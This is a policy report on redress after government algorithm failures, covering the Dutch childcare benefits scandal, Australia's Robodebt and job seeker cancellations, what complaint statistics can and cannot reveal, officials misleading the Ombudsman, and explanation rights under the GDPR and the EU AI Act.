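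By October the government expected to miss its target, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the total budget was approaching €12 billion. That is about €170,000 for every parent who applied, including those officials turned down, although the money also pays for staff and other kinds of help.

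Parents can go to court over a late decision, and some demand penalty payments. On 2 December 2026 the Council of State concluded that it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on actual damage, so it will keep giving Toeslagen two weeks as standard (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). A short deadline gives parents some leverage. But if Toeslagen misses it, taxpayers pay the penalty, and if officials respond by putting those parents first, parents who did not sue will wait longer.

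Some parents still lack the information they need to claim. Parents whom Toeslagen wrongly labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence can receive a payment. If Toeslagen refuses, a parent who suspects they had the label has to argue about an entry in a system they cannot see. The Council of State ordered Toeslagen on 25 November to disclose more in these cases, according to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026).

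Children have waited even longer for an answer. In November 2025 Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam (2025) told parliament that young people from these families had been asking for years for a solution to their student debts. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that, despite an earlier promise, the government would not for now re-examine the files of all the children whom authorities had removed from their homes.

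In a case brought by the children of one affected parent, a court in The Hague went further and held the state liable for the harm they had suffered, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The judgment concerns one family, but Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have already put questions to the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts follow, the state will face a new group of claimants, whose losses, such as an unfinished education, are even harder to measure.

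### Apologies and protection for the next person

An apology should say who did what. When the Australian government announced the second Robodebt settlement, Attorney-General Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government's policies. Her criticism may be justified, but condemning a political opponent is different from apologising for what a department did. A person who received a debt notice might value a letter from Services Australia more, particularly if it confirmed that they had done nothing wrong.

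Payments to earlier claimants and improvements for future ones do not always come together. The 232 Dutch families won better procedures for others in 2017, when Toeslagen said that it no longer ended benefits during an investigation, but the families were still waiting for a general solution. In June 2026, Toeslagen also began sending redesigned decisions that show more clearly how it calculated a benefit. In Australia, the Robodebt refunds and settlements did not prevent the job seeker cancellations, which began in April 2022, while the government was still paying out the first settlement.

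### When can an agency repair every case at once?

An agency can correct cases automatically if the same rule caused every error and its own records show what the result should have been. The Robodebt refunds came close to this. Finding the debts was slow, but once staff had established that a debt was based on averaging, they knew how much to return. The job seekers' lost benefit was also easy to calculate, but DEWR asked what an official would have decided in 2022, which its records could not show.

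Harm that differs from person to person has to be assessed individually. Two Dutch families might each have lost €800 a month in benefit. One had savings and was merely angry, while in the other the mother gave up her job because she could not pay for childcare, and the family fell behind with the rent. Toeslagen's records would show the same €800 for both, so someone has to ask the second family what happened and decide how much of it the benefit decision caused.

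The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants DEWR to apply the lessons of the 964 cases to other errors in the system. It cites a newspaper analysis which found that Australia had illegally cancelled the payments of more than 300,000 people. Reviewing that many cases one by one would probably take years. DEWR would need a general rule that paid most people based on its records and kept individual review for those who had lost more.

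An agency could combine automatic payments with individual assessment. It would first pay everyone the amount that its records support, without an application, and then invite claims for further losses, deducting the first payment from any later award. Under the Robodebt settlement, people must choose between a fixed sum and an assessed claim, so someone who badly needs A$1,750 this winter has a strong reason to give up a larger claim for illness that might not pay out until 2028. Paying first would cost more because more people would seek assessments, which take staff time, but people short of money would no longer have to give up part of their claim.

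## How much can complaints reveal about a system's errors?

Ombudsmen cannot easily tell whether people who never complain lost nothing or gave up. DEWR had the same difficulty with job seekers who did not answer its letters about compensation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 331 complaints about Robodebt in five months, but the scheme eventually raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

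### Who complains and who does not

Before complaining, a person has to notice a decision, suspect it is wrong, find out where to object and decide objecting is worth the effort. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) shows how much persistence this can take.

A man the report calls Mr D was living in Australia on a bridging visa, which let him stay while he applied for protection. The Department of Home Affairs refused him protection and he appealed. The tribunal split his family's case between two divisions. The first sent his application back to Home Affairs for a new decision. Three months later, the second said it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with his case. Home Affairs recorded the second result without the reason, so in October 2023 its software treated him as someone who had not made a proper appeal and unlawfully cancelled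 his visa.

Mr D's lawyer sent Home Affairs the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply for a new visa, wrongly rejected two applications, and told him to stop making further complaints. His employer had suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months. Home Affairs granted his third application but did not apologise or tell him he could claim compensation.

Mr D had a lawyer, a document that proved the mistake and a family to support. Someone without a lawyer might have given up after the second refusal.

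Job seekers have another reason not to complain, because the provider they want to complain about can also suspend their payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, people made 11,652 complaints about employment services in the two years from July 2022, an average of about 5,800 a year. Providers suspended payments almost 1.4 million times in 2023–24, so even if every complaint had been about a suspension, there would have been less than one for every 200 suspensions. The complaint count leaves out complaints that people made directly to their providers, which DEWR could not see.

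There is little direct evidence on how many people fear reprisals. According to the Antipoverty Centre's newsletter, apcentre, when the government abolished ParentsNext, a programme for parents on benefits, a minister said she did not want people "living in fear" of losing their payments. She was not talking about complaints, but someone with that fear has an obvious reason not to annoy their provider by complaining.

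Other people may be ill, may struggle with English, or may not know that a fact about their lives matters. The best evidence is from Services Australia's capability assessments. In one quarter, 61% of the "not capable" findings were based on newly disclosed information (the same report gives 60% elsewhere). An official interviewed these people about their circumstances, so they did not have to complain.

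Interviews also miss people. The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the result depended most on how well a person could speak up and whether they would share personal details with an official they didn't know. Some of the people whom Services Australia found capable may simply have explained themselves badly.

### Why half of the reviews is not half of the decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, people ask for a review of 400, and the reviewers overturn 200. Nobody has looked at the other 9,600, so the system could have made anywhere from 200 mistakes (2%), if all of those are right, to 9,800 (98%), if all of them are wrong.

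Estimating the error rate across all decisions requires knowing how much more likely people with wrong decisions were to ask for a review. The reviewers found that half of the decisions they examined were wrong. If people with wrong decisions were nine times as likely to ask as people with right ones, one in ten of all decisions was wrong. If they were *r* times as likely to ask, the error rate is 1 / (1 + *r*).

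| How likely someone with a wrong decision is to ask, compared with someone with a right one | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 49 times as likely | 200 | 2% |
| 9 times as likely | 1,000 | 10% |
| Equally likely | 5,000 | 50% |
| One-ninth as likely | 9,000 | 90% |
| One forty-ninth as likely | 9,800 | 98% |

People who receive wrong decisions are usually more likely to ask, so the bottom rows are unlikely. They are still possible, because a system may make most of its mistakes about people who are too ill to object.

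If the agency instead picks 400 of the 10,000 decisions at random and finds mistakes in 200, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 5 percentage points, so the error rate is very probably between 45% and 55%. The reviewers do the same amount of work as before, but they can now also estimate how many of the other 9,600 decisions are wrong.

### How often do employment providers get it wrong?

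The Ombudsman's December 2025 report gives three figures for how often officials disagreed with employment services providers. Each concerns a different group of people.

| Check | Result | Whose cases |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's investigations, April 2022 to July 2024 | Rejected 27% of 18,170 reported failures | People already in the Penalty Zone |
| Services Australia's capability assessments, July to September 2024 | Found 51% of 3,820 people not capable | Mostly people with five demerits |
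| DEWR's desk checks, July 2022 to July 2024 | Removed 17% to 19% of recorded failures | People moving towards or into the Penalty Zone, or sent early to a capability review |

The 27% is the most useful of these figures because Services Australia investigated the failures without waiting for anyone to complain. However, it covers only the Penalty Zone. Services Australia does not review demerits, so the figure provides little information about mistakes that providers make earlier.

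The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. In about 7% of the rejections there had been no failure, for instance because the person had attended on time or had not received proper notice. These cases made up only about 2% of all failures that providers reported. In another 10% of rejections the person was going through a major personal crisis, which the provider may or may not have known about.

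The 51% is not an error rate. The Ombudsman wrote in a draft that Services Australia had "overturned" 51% of provider decisions, and the agency objected that a capability assessment does not overturn anything. The objection is fair because a provider may have set reasonable requirements before the person fell ill. The Ombudsman reworded the sentence but kept "overturned" in the heading. The people assessed had also repeatedly failed to meet their requirements, so their requirements were more likely to be unsuitable than those of most of Australia's 652,300 job seekers.

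DEWR found another kind of mistake in early 2024 by reviewing providers' own capability interviews. In 54% of the interviews it reviewed, the provider had not followed the correct procedure for updating the requirements of people it had found not capable. Few job seekers would know the procedure well enough to complain.

DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, which groups had complained or the outcomes of their complaints. It began recording outcomes in March 2025.

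### What the aged care reviews can show

Older people or their families have to ask for a review of their aged care class, so these reviews resemble the 400 in the example. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that 989 requests were made between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. An opposition release, The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, also mentions a nearly six-fold rise. Liao writes for a trade website and does not say where the figures come from.

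The department had finalised 606 of the requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed. That figure leaves out 215 people who withdrew, perhaps because a new assessment had solved the problem, because they were tired of waiting, or because they thought they would lose. Including them would put the share between 30%, if all of them would have lost, and 79%, if all would have won.

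The share of all aged care decisions that were wrong is far less certain. EconoTimes reports more than 200,000 assessments for 2024–25. At that pace, the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1% of roughly 117,000 assessments in the seven months to June. It is not known how much more likely people with wrong decisions were to ask for a review. If they were 50 times as likely, the 59% would imply an error rate of about 3%, and if they were ten times as likely, about 13%.

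A review may also miss the mistakes that worry critics most, because reviewers must follow the same Rules as the algorithm and may have to uphold a result that underestimates the person's needs.

The minister insisted in March 2026 that complaints were minimal, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. HelloCare (2026) reports that the government also cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence that the system worked, while others in the sector said it might show how hard older people found the process. A very low rate would be somewhat reassuring if asking for a review were easy and people knew what to look for. Robodebt is a warning against relying on a low rate, since fewer than one in 100 of the people DHS wrote to about a review asked for one.

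### Finding a fault and counting it

Complaints are good at revealing some kinds of failure early. The aged care tool attracted hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups within months of its launch, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Ombudsman announced an investigation in mid-April, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted, less than six months after the launch. Liao reports that on 3 June the government created a priority assessment route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases.

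A random sample might have missed this problem. If one applicant in 1,000 had motor neurone disease, a sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of including nobody with it. Families could notice the problem without a sample because they were watching a relative deteriorate.

Random checks also need a right answer to compare with, which is much easier to find for whether a visa was lawfully cancelled than for an aged care assessment. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that experts can disagree about how much support a person needs, and that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use.

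Mr D's complaint exposed a fault that could recur whenever Home Affairs records a tribunal's result without its reason, but it did not show how many other people the fault had affected. Home Affairs agreed to all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of how staff record tribunal decisions, but none involved looking for anyone else affected. Home Affairs could do this by listing every bridging visa that the software cancelled after a "no jurisdiction" result and reading the tribunal's reasons.

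Complaints are a poor way to find errors that the people affected cannot see. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, some errors in the job seeker system dated back to 2018, but the media did not report them until late 2024 and early 2025. In New South Wales, complaints about garnishee orders fell once fewer people found their accounts empty, although the software was still issuing the orders unlawfully.

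The number of complaints also rises and falls with an agency's activity. Complaints to Australia's Tax Ombudsman rose by 180% in two years while the tax office's debt collection put more pressure on taxpayers, according to *Complaints to Tax Ombudsman skyrocket by 180% in 2 years* (Santhebennur, 2026). If the office had contacted 2.8 times as many debtors, that alone could explain the whole increase, with no rise in its error rate.

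### Why complaints can hide discrimination

First Nations people accounted for 46% of the unlawful cancellations but only 16% of the service's users, which implies that a First Nations job seeker was about four and a half times as likely to be affected as other job seekers. DEWR could see this because it had a list of everyone affected.

Complaints alone could have hidden the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 unlawful cancellations, 460 of them affecting First Nations people. If one in 20 of the First Nations people complains and one in five of the others does, the ombudsman receives 23 complaints from First Nations people and 108 from others. First Nations people then make up about 18% of complainants, close to their 16% share of job seekers, so the complaints would not show that the cancellations affected them disproportionately.

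The full list does not show what caused the difference between the groups. The software treated everyone at the third penalty alike, so the difference probably arose earlier, for instance in who received demerits or whose excuses officials accepted. To find out, DEWR would need to compare the groups at each of those stages.

### Systems that nobody has complained about

An ombudsman can also ask agencies what software they use. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) reports on a survey that the office commissioned from university researchers. It lists 275 systems, 198 in state bodies and 77 in local councils. Some only help an official to decide, and the NSW Ombudsman (2024) told a Senate committee that agencies were still planning some of them.

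The Ombudsman did not use legal powers to get this information, and the researchers accepted what agencies told them. Their first list had 213 systems, and several departments had not replied. The Ombudsman then sent every department the entries for its area, said he intended to publish them, and asked for corrections. All of them replied, including those that had ignored the survey.

Few departments had a single unit that knew about all their systems. Some officials suggested that publishing even a system's name could create a security risk. Others said informally that they worried about unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using the software.

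The survey has the same weakness as complaints, because agencies chose whether to answer. Only 35 of the state's 128 councils replied, and 14 of them reported the 77 systems. The total for all councils would be 77 if the other 93 used no automation, and about 280 if they used it at the same rate as those that replied. The NSW Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would not produce a complete register.

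The list also doesn't show whether any of the systems is accurate or fair, but it does suggest where to look. Agencies reported that fewer than half of the systems in the researchers' data had any legal input at the design stage, and very few had a clear public statement that they were in use. An ombudsman could start with systems that apply a statute, were designed without a lawyer's help, and are unknown to the people they affect.

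## Why did the ombudsman fail to stop Robodebt?

Complaints alerted the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office to Robodebt. Its staff asked the Department of Human Services (DHS) detailed questions in December 2016, three months after the full launch, and opened an own-motion investigation on 11 January 2017. Glenn, the Acting Ombudsman, reported that April. He did not say that it was unlawful for DHS to base a debt on averaged income alone, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years.

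In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) sets out the emails and meeting notes in order, so readers can now compare what the officials knew with what they told the Ombudsman.

### What officials knew before the investigation

DHS ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security law. In December 2014 a DSS lawyer advised that the legislation would not support DHS's plan to calculate benefits from averaged income. In its February 2015 brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, DHS passed on a warning that the law would have to change.

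Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, told DHS that it could not use averaging without new legislation. On 27 February 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, told DSS officials that a revised plan would not involve averaging. He also removed references to averaging from the budget proposal and added a statement that DHS would assess income as before. But the plan still relied on averaging, and a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

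By then several DSS officials knew that averaging was still in the plan. They or their seniors had come to accept DHS's argument that averaging was lawful if people first had a chance to dispute the figures. Nobody obtained new legal advice to support this change of mind.

### A meeting and a new legal opinion

The Ombudsman's staff raised the legal question early. At a briefing on 6 January 2017, DHS told them that averaging was not new. The staff noted that DHS should send them the provision that allowed it.

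On Sunday 15 January, the day before DSS was due to meet the Ombudsman's staff, DHS told Wilson that it used averaging "as a last resort". The phrase no longer meant that officers had first tried to get the real figures from the employer.

At the meeting, Wilson gave an overview from notes that DHS had prepared. Neither she nor the other DSS officials present mentioned the 2014 advice, which a colleague had emailed to senior DSS staff the day before. A DHS manager who attended reported that the Ombudsman's staff were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how DHS had carried it out.

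That day DSS asked one of its lawyers, Anne Pulford, for new advice. Pulford later testified that the official who phoned her conveyed that the department needed a legal justification. By late afternoon she had told her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Two days later DSS put its question in writing, asking whether DHS could use averaging as a last resort if the recipient had supplied no information about when they earned the money. DSS did not mention that DHS had stopped asking employers.

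Pulford replied on 24 January that it could, but stressed that her advice was general and that she had given it without details of the data or the period. Five days earlier, a DSS briefing note had already described senior staff as comfortable that the process was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Pulford's advice was wrong and that pressure on her had influenced it.

DHS had its own doubts. In January, its lawyers had drafted tentative arguments for averaging, and they had prepared to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service. The Royal Commission found that the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, had halted the response to a request for legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by Campbell.

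### An invitation to "co-write" the report

On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent DHS an outline of its report, including early observations and recommendations, and asked for comments. A DHS manager told colleagues that this was a chance to "effectively co-write the report", since the office was short of time and could copy and paste what DHS sent. Another manager wanted to remove problem areas, "particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness", and complained that words such as "improve" implied that something was wrong.

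An ombudsman has to let an agency correct mistakes, and DHS knew the system better than anyone. But the office asked for comments while it was still forming its views, and DHS treated the request as a negotiation. It is unclear how much of DHS's wording the office adopted. The published passage on accuracy suited DHS, but the report also criticised the scheme's planning and recommended that DHS "further improve" its service, so DHS did not get everything it wanted.

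DHS also had considerable control over the evidence. After meeting the Ombudsman's staff on 3 February, DHS listed what it would send, including any legal advice that it "thinks would be useful". The advice it supplied covered the process for making decisions but not the method of calculating income.

### Two requests for the legal advice

On 19 February Louise Macleod, a senior member of the Ombudsman's staff, asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. Two DSS officials thought the request covered only the new advice. The department's lawyers disagreed, and the officials drafted a reply enclosing both the 2014 and the 2017 advice.

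By the afternoon of 23 February, somebody had removed the 2014 advice from the reply. No document shows who did it, but Wilson approved the shorter version and later conceded that she had probably made the change.

The omission did not work for long, because DHS had already given the office the 2015 brief to Morrison, which mentioned the need for new legislation. On 24 February Macleod asked DSS for the advice behind that statement, along with any related notes and emails.

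On 1 March, DSS sent both pieces of advice with the false explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different plan. The first draft had stated that it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or DHS had later changed it. Catherine Halbert, a DSS manager who had not worked on the scheme when DSS changed its mind in 2015, commented that DHS had adjusted the process and that DSS had come to understand it better. In less than a day, a colleague rewrote the draft to state this as fact, and Wilson approved it after asking for one word to be changed.

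| Date in 2017 | What DHS and DSS gave the Ombudsman's office |
|---|---|
| 6 January | DHS's assurance that averaging was not new |
| 16 January | DSS's overview, without the 2014 advice |
| 20 January | The 2015 ministerial brief, which mentioned the need for new legislation |
| 24 January | DHS's legal advice on process |
| 23 February | The 2017 DSS advice that averaging could be lawful |
| 1 March | Both pieces of DSS advice, with the false explanation |

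### The appendix that the office left out

Macleod and her legal team were not persuaded. In a draft appendix dated 10 March, they described how averaging worked, identified its defects and concluded that the statute did not authorise it. The office removed this analysis before publication and, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, nobody has explained why.

Two days before the date of that draft, the tribunal member Terry Carney had reached much the same view in the case of a woman with a debt of A$7,452. He decided that an average could at most justify further enquiries and could not prove a debt. DHS's lawyers advised against an appeal, and DHS accepted the decision. By 19 April its staff were compiling a list of ten tribunal decisions against debts from the online system.

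Glenn's report, published on 10 April, said the office was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS" when it made the decision. By that test, even the A$6,630 debt in the earlier worked example was accurate, although the person owed nothing. The finding showed that the software calculated the debts correctly but left open whether DHS could lawfully use the result.

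### How the finding protected the scheme

DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems and resumed it after the report. Ministers and officials then answered doubts about the scheme by citing an independent investigation. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises the report as finding that the system complied with legislation and policy, so ministers under pressure were unlikely to read it more narrowly.

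Glenn's finding that the data matching was unchanged was particularly helpful to DHS. In February, the department had drafted a line for a minister's adviser saying that its method of assessing income and calculating debts had "fundamentally remained the same" since the early 1990s. The comparison between tax and benefit records had not changed, but DHS had changed what it did after finding a mismatch.

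Legal criticism continued in July 2017, when a leading barrister, Peter Hanks, gave the main lecture at an administrative law conference and described defects similar to those in the deleted appendix. Macleod was also due to speak there about lessons from the scheme. Before the conference, DHS's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, suggested asking for an advance copy of Macleod's speech to prepare for press coverage.

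In 2018 Renee Leon, Campbell's successor at DHS, asked Musolino whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino dishonestly overstated the arguments for averaging, though the later investigation cleared her of corruption. Only in September 2019 did the Solicitor-General, the federal government's senior legal adviser, conclude that parts of the averaging process breached social security law.

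Roughly four in five of the scheme's reviews of benefit recipients took place after the Ombudsman began investigating. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Not all of the reviews relied on averaging or produced a debt.

### Where the two inquiries disagree

The Royal Commission and the corruption investigation both concluded that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, but they differed on much else.

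| Issue | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about the 2014 advice on 16 January | Misleading | Not misleading, as the meeting only settled the scope of the investigation |
| Leaving out the 2014 advice on 23 February | Wilson tried to conceal it | Wilson intentionally withheld it |
| The false explanation of 1 March | Wilson and Halbert both knew it was false | Wilson knew; no proof that Halbert did |
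| Not sending the instructions given to the lawyer in 2014 | Deliberate concealment | Probably nobody thought of them |
| Musolino's legal advice in 2017 and 2018 | Dishonest | No corrupt conduct |

The case against Wilson was largely circumstantial. She said she had believed until 15 January 2017 that DHS had dropped averaging. The Deputy Commissioner who led the investigation reasoned that someone who had believed this would have been outraged to learn the truth and reported it. Instead, Wilson helped DHS present its case the next day. The Deputy Commissioner thought Wilson feared being blamed for letting the scheme through. Wilson denied any intention to mislead and pointed to her record of opposing programmes she thought unlawful.

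The evidence about the explanation of DHS's adjustments is stronger than the evidence about the missing 2014 advice. Two other officials had independently thought that the first request did not cover the advice, and the Deputy Commissioner would have been inclined to believe Wilson on that point alone. But Wilson had dealt with DHS herself in 2015, so she was well placed to see that the explanation was untrue. Halbert had to reconstruct events from emails and other people's recollections, and had nothing from 2015 to hide.

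The Deputy Commissioner found that Wilson and Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by performing their official duties dishonestly, in Withnell's case by misleading DSS in 2015. The Deputy Commissioner also found that the other four people, Halbert, Musolino, Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

These findings required proof on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not use what Wilson and Withnell had said in the corruption hearings, and without it the evidence was too weak. The Deputy Commissioner therefore referred neither for prosecution.

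The findings also came late. The anti-corruption body decided in April 2024 not to investigate the six people referred to it. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them.

It is also disputed why the consultancy PwC never delivered its review of the scheme. DHS paid about A$939,000 for the review, and PwC completed a 106-page report in mid-2017. Neither has a written record of why it was not delivered. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to provide it, so that the Ombudsman would not discover that the scheme was unlawful. The draft's main points, that the scheme's aims were sound but its implementation needed a redesign, would have embarrassed DHS but did not address the law.

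### Was the office deceived, or did it let the question go?

Officials gave the office a false account and are responsible for it, but their deception does not fully explain the report. By 10 March the office had the 2014 advice, a ministerial brief that mentioned new legislation, and its own lawyers' view that averaging was unauthorised. The Deputy Commissioner took the deleted appendix as proof that the office had not been misled in any relevant way.

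That goes too far. The false explanation may not have convinced Macleod's team, but it could still have made their superiors doubt the team's conclusion, since both departments were insisting the scheme was lawful. The Deputy Commissioner also thought Macleod would have asked specifically for the lawyer's 2014 instructions if she had wanted them. But her request for "any other notes, documents or emails" already covered them, and an investigator should not have to name a document she has never seen.

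Still, the office made several choices that weakened its investigation:

- It said it would not comment on the policy behind the scheme, and ended up leaving out the separate question of whether the scheme was lawful.
- It relied on informal requests. Pulford reminded her colleagues in February that the Ombudsman could issue a formal notice, after which they would have very few grounds for withholding anything.
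- It judged accuracy by the information DHS held, when DHS had stopped collecting the information that would have shown its errors.
- It published neither its lawyers' analysis nor the fact that DSS had received conflicting advice.

Glenn said at the time that agencies decide on the best information they have and can decide again when they learn more. On this reasoning, the accuracy of a debt depended on people responding, so the office concentrated on whether they could understand and use the system. He also thanked DHS for its cooperation. The office's reasoning would be sound if the law had allowed DHS to use an average whenever someone did not reply, but that was in dispute.

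Without settling the law itself, the office could have reported that DSS's advice conflicted and recommended that the government seek the Solicitor-General's opinion before DHS sent any more letters. Or it could have commissioned an opinion, as the NSW Ombudsman later did over Revenue NSW's garnishee orders. DHS might still have refused to stop, but it would have had to defend the scheme against a published legal objection, and it could not have cited the report as an endorsement.

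### A duty to assist the Ombudsman

The Royal Commission recommended a statutory duty on agency heads to ensure that their staff use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman's own-motion investigations, and a matching duty on the staff. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It promised laws to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers and place obligations on officials who respond to investigations, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. By 2026 the measures on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman were in place, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought them sufficient to prevent similar conduct.

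The new duty to make a genuine effort to assist the Ombudsman is more likely to affect officials who stay silent than those who lie. Knowingly giving the Ombudsman false information could already be a crime in 2017, with a penalty of up to 12 months in prison. But on 16 January 2017 no one had asked DSS for legal advice, so the officials could leave out the 2014 opinion without lying. The new duty would make that omission harder to justify.

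There is little evidence yet that the duty works. The head of the employment department alerted the Ombudsman to the cancelled job seeker payments, but only 14 months after lawyers first raised the problem. Neither that case nor the health department's failure to comply with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations shows whether officials now hand over awkward legal advice before being asked.

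The Ombudsman could collect that evidence by recording what each agency supplied at the first request and what emerged later. If important documents kept appearing late, the office would know that the duty was not working and which agencies were responsible.

The office has become more willing to make legal findings. In 2017 it avoided the question of whether Robodebt was lawful, but in 2025 it called the job seeker cancellations contrary to law. That was an easier finding because the employment department had already received advice pointing to the same conclusion. The office will face a harder test when an agency insists that its system is lawful and the Ombudsman's own lawyers disagree.

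### The British review

The United Kingdom is considering whether its ombudsmen should look for systemic problems more actively. In March 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which oversees standards in public life, chose this as the subject of its first review. The review follows scandals such as Horizon, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of Post Office branch managers.

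Public ombudsmen in England generally need a complaint before they can investigate, but those in Northern Ireland and Wales can start investigations themselves. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's November update, *Ombudsman Review*, says the evidence suggests that this power has helped uncover the mistreatment of people who could not complain. More than 150 members of the public have given evidence to the review. The Institute for Government, a think tank that gave evidence in April, supports the review in *The Ethics and Integrity Commission is right to review the ombuds landscape*.

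The main worry is that large investigations could take staff away from individual complaints, which are already rising partly because of artificial intelligence. The Ethics and Integrity Commission plans to publish its recommendations in February 2027.

Robodebt supports the case for letting ombudsmen investigate without a complaint, but it also shows how little that power may achieve alone. Australia's Ombudsman had the power and used it within months of the scheme's launch. If English ombudsmen gain it, they will also need a right to see agencies' legal advice, money for independent lawyers, and a rule that they publish any serious legal doubt they have not resolved. The publication rule would cost least and would have made the most difference in April 2017, when the office had already written down the doubt in its own draft.

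## Do legal rights to an explanation give people what they needed?

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman could have used formal powers to demand the advice behind Robodebt, but the people who received the debts could only use whatever rights the law gave them to ask for an explanation. Several countries have since strengthened such rights or promised to. The complaints suggest that a good letter covers five things: the decision and its date, the facts used, how they led to the result, what evidence would change it, and how to challenge it. No country examined here guarantees people all five.

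### The European Union's data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU, including public authorities, use personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public agencies mostly rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards.

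Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision of this kind, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, citing trade secrets, would not explain the rating properly.

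The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

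This standard would have been useful for Robodebt. In the earlier worked example, DHS would have had to explain that it had assumed the person had A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefit, and that they would have had no debt if they had no income in those fortnights. The person would still have needed to know whether DHS accepted bank statements.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems, even when an official made the final decision. These systems include AI used to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential public benefits. The agency must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Under this rule, a Dutch parent could have learned that a model had selected her application and that the official had then found a receipt missing.

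Few people can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but amendments adopted that summer postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for benefits and similar uses. The amendments did not change Article 86, but the right depends on the high-risk category, so people probably cannot enforce it until those rules apply.

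The delay may be longer for software already in use. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally exempts older high-risk systems from the Act until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launched a model in 2025 and has not significantly changed its design might therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until then.

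The Act also covers only AI. Its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written by people, which would leave out Robodebt's averaging formula and the job seeker cancellations. The boundary is uncertain, because the amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a new list of AI technologies meant for the bodies that certify AI systems. Australia's aged care tool, which uses regression equations, might fall on either side.

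Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires if they need it for their work. Under the amended text, they request it from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must get it from the agency or the developer where necessary. France's Défenseur des droits fits the description of such a body well, but whether a general ombudsman qualifies depends on its mandate and on the list that each member state draws up.

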